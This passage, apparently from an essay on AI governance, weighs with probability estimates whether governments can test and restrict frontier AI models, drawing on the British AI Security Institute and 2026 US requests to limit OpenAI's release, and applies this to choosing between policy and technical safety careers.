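A prime minister wanted the institute, it cost little, hardly anyone organised against it, and the companies were willing to take part, if slowly. These conditions raise the chance that even a clumsy government would succeed. If that chance should be 0.3 rather than 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and a pessimist who started at 20% ends at 33%.

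Regulation could also have a prime minister's backing. Burnham chairs the Cabinet committee on AI and has taken the institute's warnings seriously. But attention would have to last much longer than it did in 2023, because a unit can start work within weeks of an announcement, while a law needs a consultation, a bill, parliamentary time and years of enforcement. Thomas argues in *Kate Bingham’s crisis method needs modifying for 'peacetime' government* that a crisis gives government a clarity of purpose that it loses in ordinary times. Sunak created similar clarity without a crisis by setting a date for a summit.

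The vaccine programme is a warning that early success may not last. According to the policy report *Mission Possible* (2023), ministers dismantled much of what had made the programme succeed, even as they copied its method for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. The Independent reported that Bingham accused the government of "dismantling" the country's defences against another pandemic. She had an obvious interest in defending her own work, but the pattern is plausible. British ministers like starting such units but are less good at keeping them going, so the AI institute's growth under three prime ministers looks like an exception.

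The second condition would hold for the Treasury, since a regulator with a few hundred staff is cheap. The burden would fall on companies that have to delay or change products, and perhaps on ministers who hope AI will bring growth, so the third condition would probably fail. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Clarke's digital units. They met little resistance from technology firms until they began to deprive those firms of government contracts, and then lobbyists reportedly tried to persuade politicians that the units were ineffective. AI companies have far more at stake in a law that could block a release.

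The fourth condition cannot hold for the part of regulation that matters, because willing companies don't need a law. A company that thinks its model is safe when the regulator thinks it is dangerous is by definition unwilling, and the institute has never had to prevail over a company in that position. The AI Security Institute described its evaluations as giving governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and it has shown that it can supply that basis. But nobody has yet tested what a British government would do with that evidence if a company refused to give way.

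### "Governments cannot" and "governments usually do not"

Many pessimistic remarks about governments are ambiguous. If "governments cannot understand AI" means that no government can, one counterexample refutes it, and Britain has supplied one. The selection effect doesn't weaken this refutation, because even if Britain were the best of a hundred governments, it would still have hired the experts and tested the models.

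One success is weak evidence against the claim that governments usually do not respond in time, because that claim is about frequency. Suppose 40 rich countries could afford an AI testing body and each has only a 5% chance of building a good one promptly. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be practically 100%. Seeing at least one success is only about 1.15 times as likely in the second case, so it barely helps us tell the two cases apart. To estimate the frequency, we also have to count the countries that did nothing.

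Most pessimists who said governments "cannot" probably meant "usually do not", and some will feel entitled to change their wording now that Britain has refuted the stronger claim. That is fair if they admit the change, because the weaker claim supports weaker advice. There is no point in asking governments to do something they cannot do, but if they usually just do not do it, asking and offering to help might make the difference. The British case fits the weaker claim rather well, given how much the safety community contributed to it.

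The same distinction applies to regulation, where Britain's long delay is an example of governments usually not acting quickly, rather than being unable to. A pessimist who predicted the delay deserves credit for the prediction, whatever the institute achieved in the meantime.

### From London to Washington

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an optimist about governments mainly needs the American government to be competent. How much of the British update carries over depends on how alike the two governments are. Let *s* be the chance that whatever made claim one true or false for Britain makes it true or false for the United States as well. If the countries have nothing in common in this respect, the American estimate stays at 20%. The blended estimate is:

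American estimate = *s* × 60% + (1 − *s*) × 20%

With *s* at one half, the British success lifts the American estimate to 40%, and with *s* at one quarter, to 30%.

There are reasons to think *s* is fairly high. Both governments had to hire from the same small field and deal with the same companies, and the American institute began in the same month as the British one, under the same influence. The reasons for a lower figure are mostly about money and politics. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at around a dozen staff in 2024, when Britain already had more than 30 technical researchers. Recruiting people for a mission also depends on their liking whoever is in charge of it, and Clarke reports doubts that the American digital units could keep attracting liberal Silicon Valley technologists after Trump succeeded Obama.

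For claim one, though, we no longer need the analogy, because the American institute has its own record. It made agreements covering five companies and ran dozens of evaluations, then lost two directors. That record is direct evidence about the United States and should count for more than what happened in the UK.

The American evidence matters most for claim two, where it is much stronger than the British evidence. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a source who said both sides regarded the model as "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos, which an export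 control order had just driven off the market.

Suppose interventions like these have a probability of 0.45 if governments can make developers accept costly limits and 0.15 if they cannot. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability of claim two from 25%, the estimate after the British evidence, to 50%. Two weeks of American action therefore raise it by 25 points, compared with five points for three years of good British testing. A ratio higher than 3 would be hard to justify, because the restrictions lasted only weeks and the administration has kept its reasons secret.

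The American requests also came from outside the agency with the testing expertise. Axios names the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, as the offices that approached OpenAI, while the testing institute sits in the Commerce Department. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use the new models. Britain has the largest testing staff but no power over releases. Neither country has yet shown that one government can both test models and control their release well, which effective regulation would require.

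It is also unclear how long the American willingness will last. The review process that officials discussed with technology leaders in August would cover only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that nobody knew whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce them. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. By October The Straits Times was carrying a Reuters judgement that this position "appears to be shifting", but it could shift back.

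American power also limits how much we can infer about British competence from Britain's access to models. Reuters described the October reversal as letting companies share models with Britain without "running afoul" of the Trump administration. If British access depends on that permission, some of the credit for years of regular testing belongs to the American government for not objecting.

### Policy work or technical work?

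These estimates matter to someone choosing a career. Suppose they value a technical safety job at 10 units. They value a policy job at 25 if the government can do what the job relies on, and at nothing if it cannot. The policy job is the better choice only if the chance that the government can do this is above 40% (10 ÷ 25).

The value of a policy job that strengthens official testing, such as helping another country set up an institute, depends on claim one. If the person considering the job gives claim one a 20% probability, the job is worth 5 and they should do technical work. At 60%, it is worth 15 and they should switch to the policy job. If they think Britain was the best of ten attempts, the probability is 28%, the job is worth 7, and they should still do technical work. The selection argument can therefore change which career the person should choose.

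The value of a job campaigning for binding limits on developers depends on claim two. The British evidence alone raises that value from 5 to 6.25, well short of 10, so the institute's success is not a good enough reason to go and campaign for a licensing law. The American interventions are a better reason, since they would bring the value to 12.5. But that figure assumes that ministers or presidents will want to use their power, which is what the campaigner has to persuade them to do.

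Separating ability from willingness matters most for career advice. Someone who thinks governments lack the ability to handle AI should lean towards technical work, or towards building that ability by joining a body like the institute. If governments are able but unwilling, more technical staff won't help much, and the shortage is of political pressure. So two people who both think governments will probably fail may have reason to choose different careers, depending on why they expect failure. Britain's problem in 2026 looks much more like unwillingness than inability.

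The numbers leave out several factors that could outweigh them. The most obvious is personal fit. A gifted engineer who hates meetings may contribute five times as much in a laboratory as in a ministry. Each extra person also adds less as a field fills up, and the institute has grown so much since 2023 that the next recruit in London probably matters less than the early ones did. A competent researcher could make more difference in a country whose institute has barely started. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024, they found no public updates on Canada's institute, although the government had set aside C$50 million for it.

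The choice is also less stark than when most of the pessimists formed their views. In 2021 there were few places where someone could do both kinds of work at once. The institute now employs people to do technical safety research inside a government, and its short contracts let a researcher try this for two years without giving up a career elsewhere.
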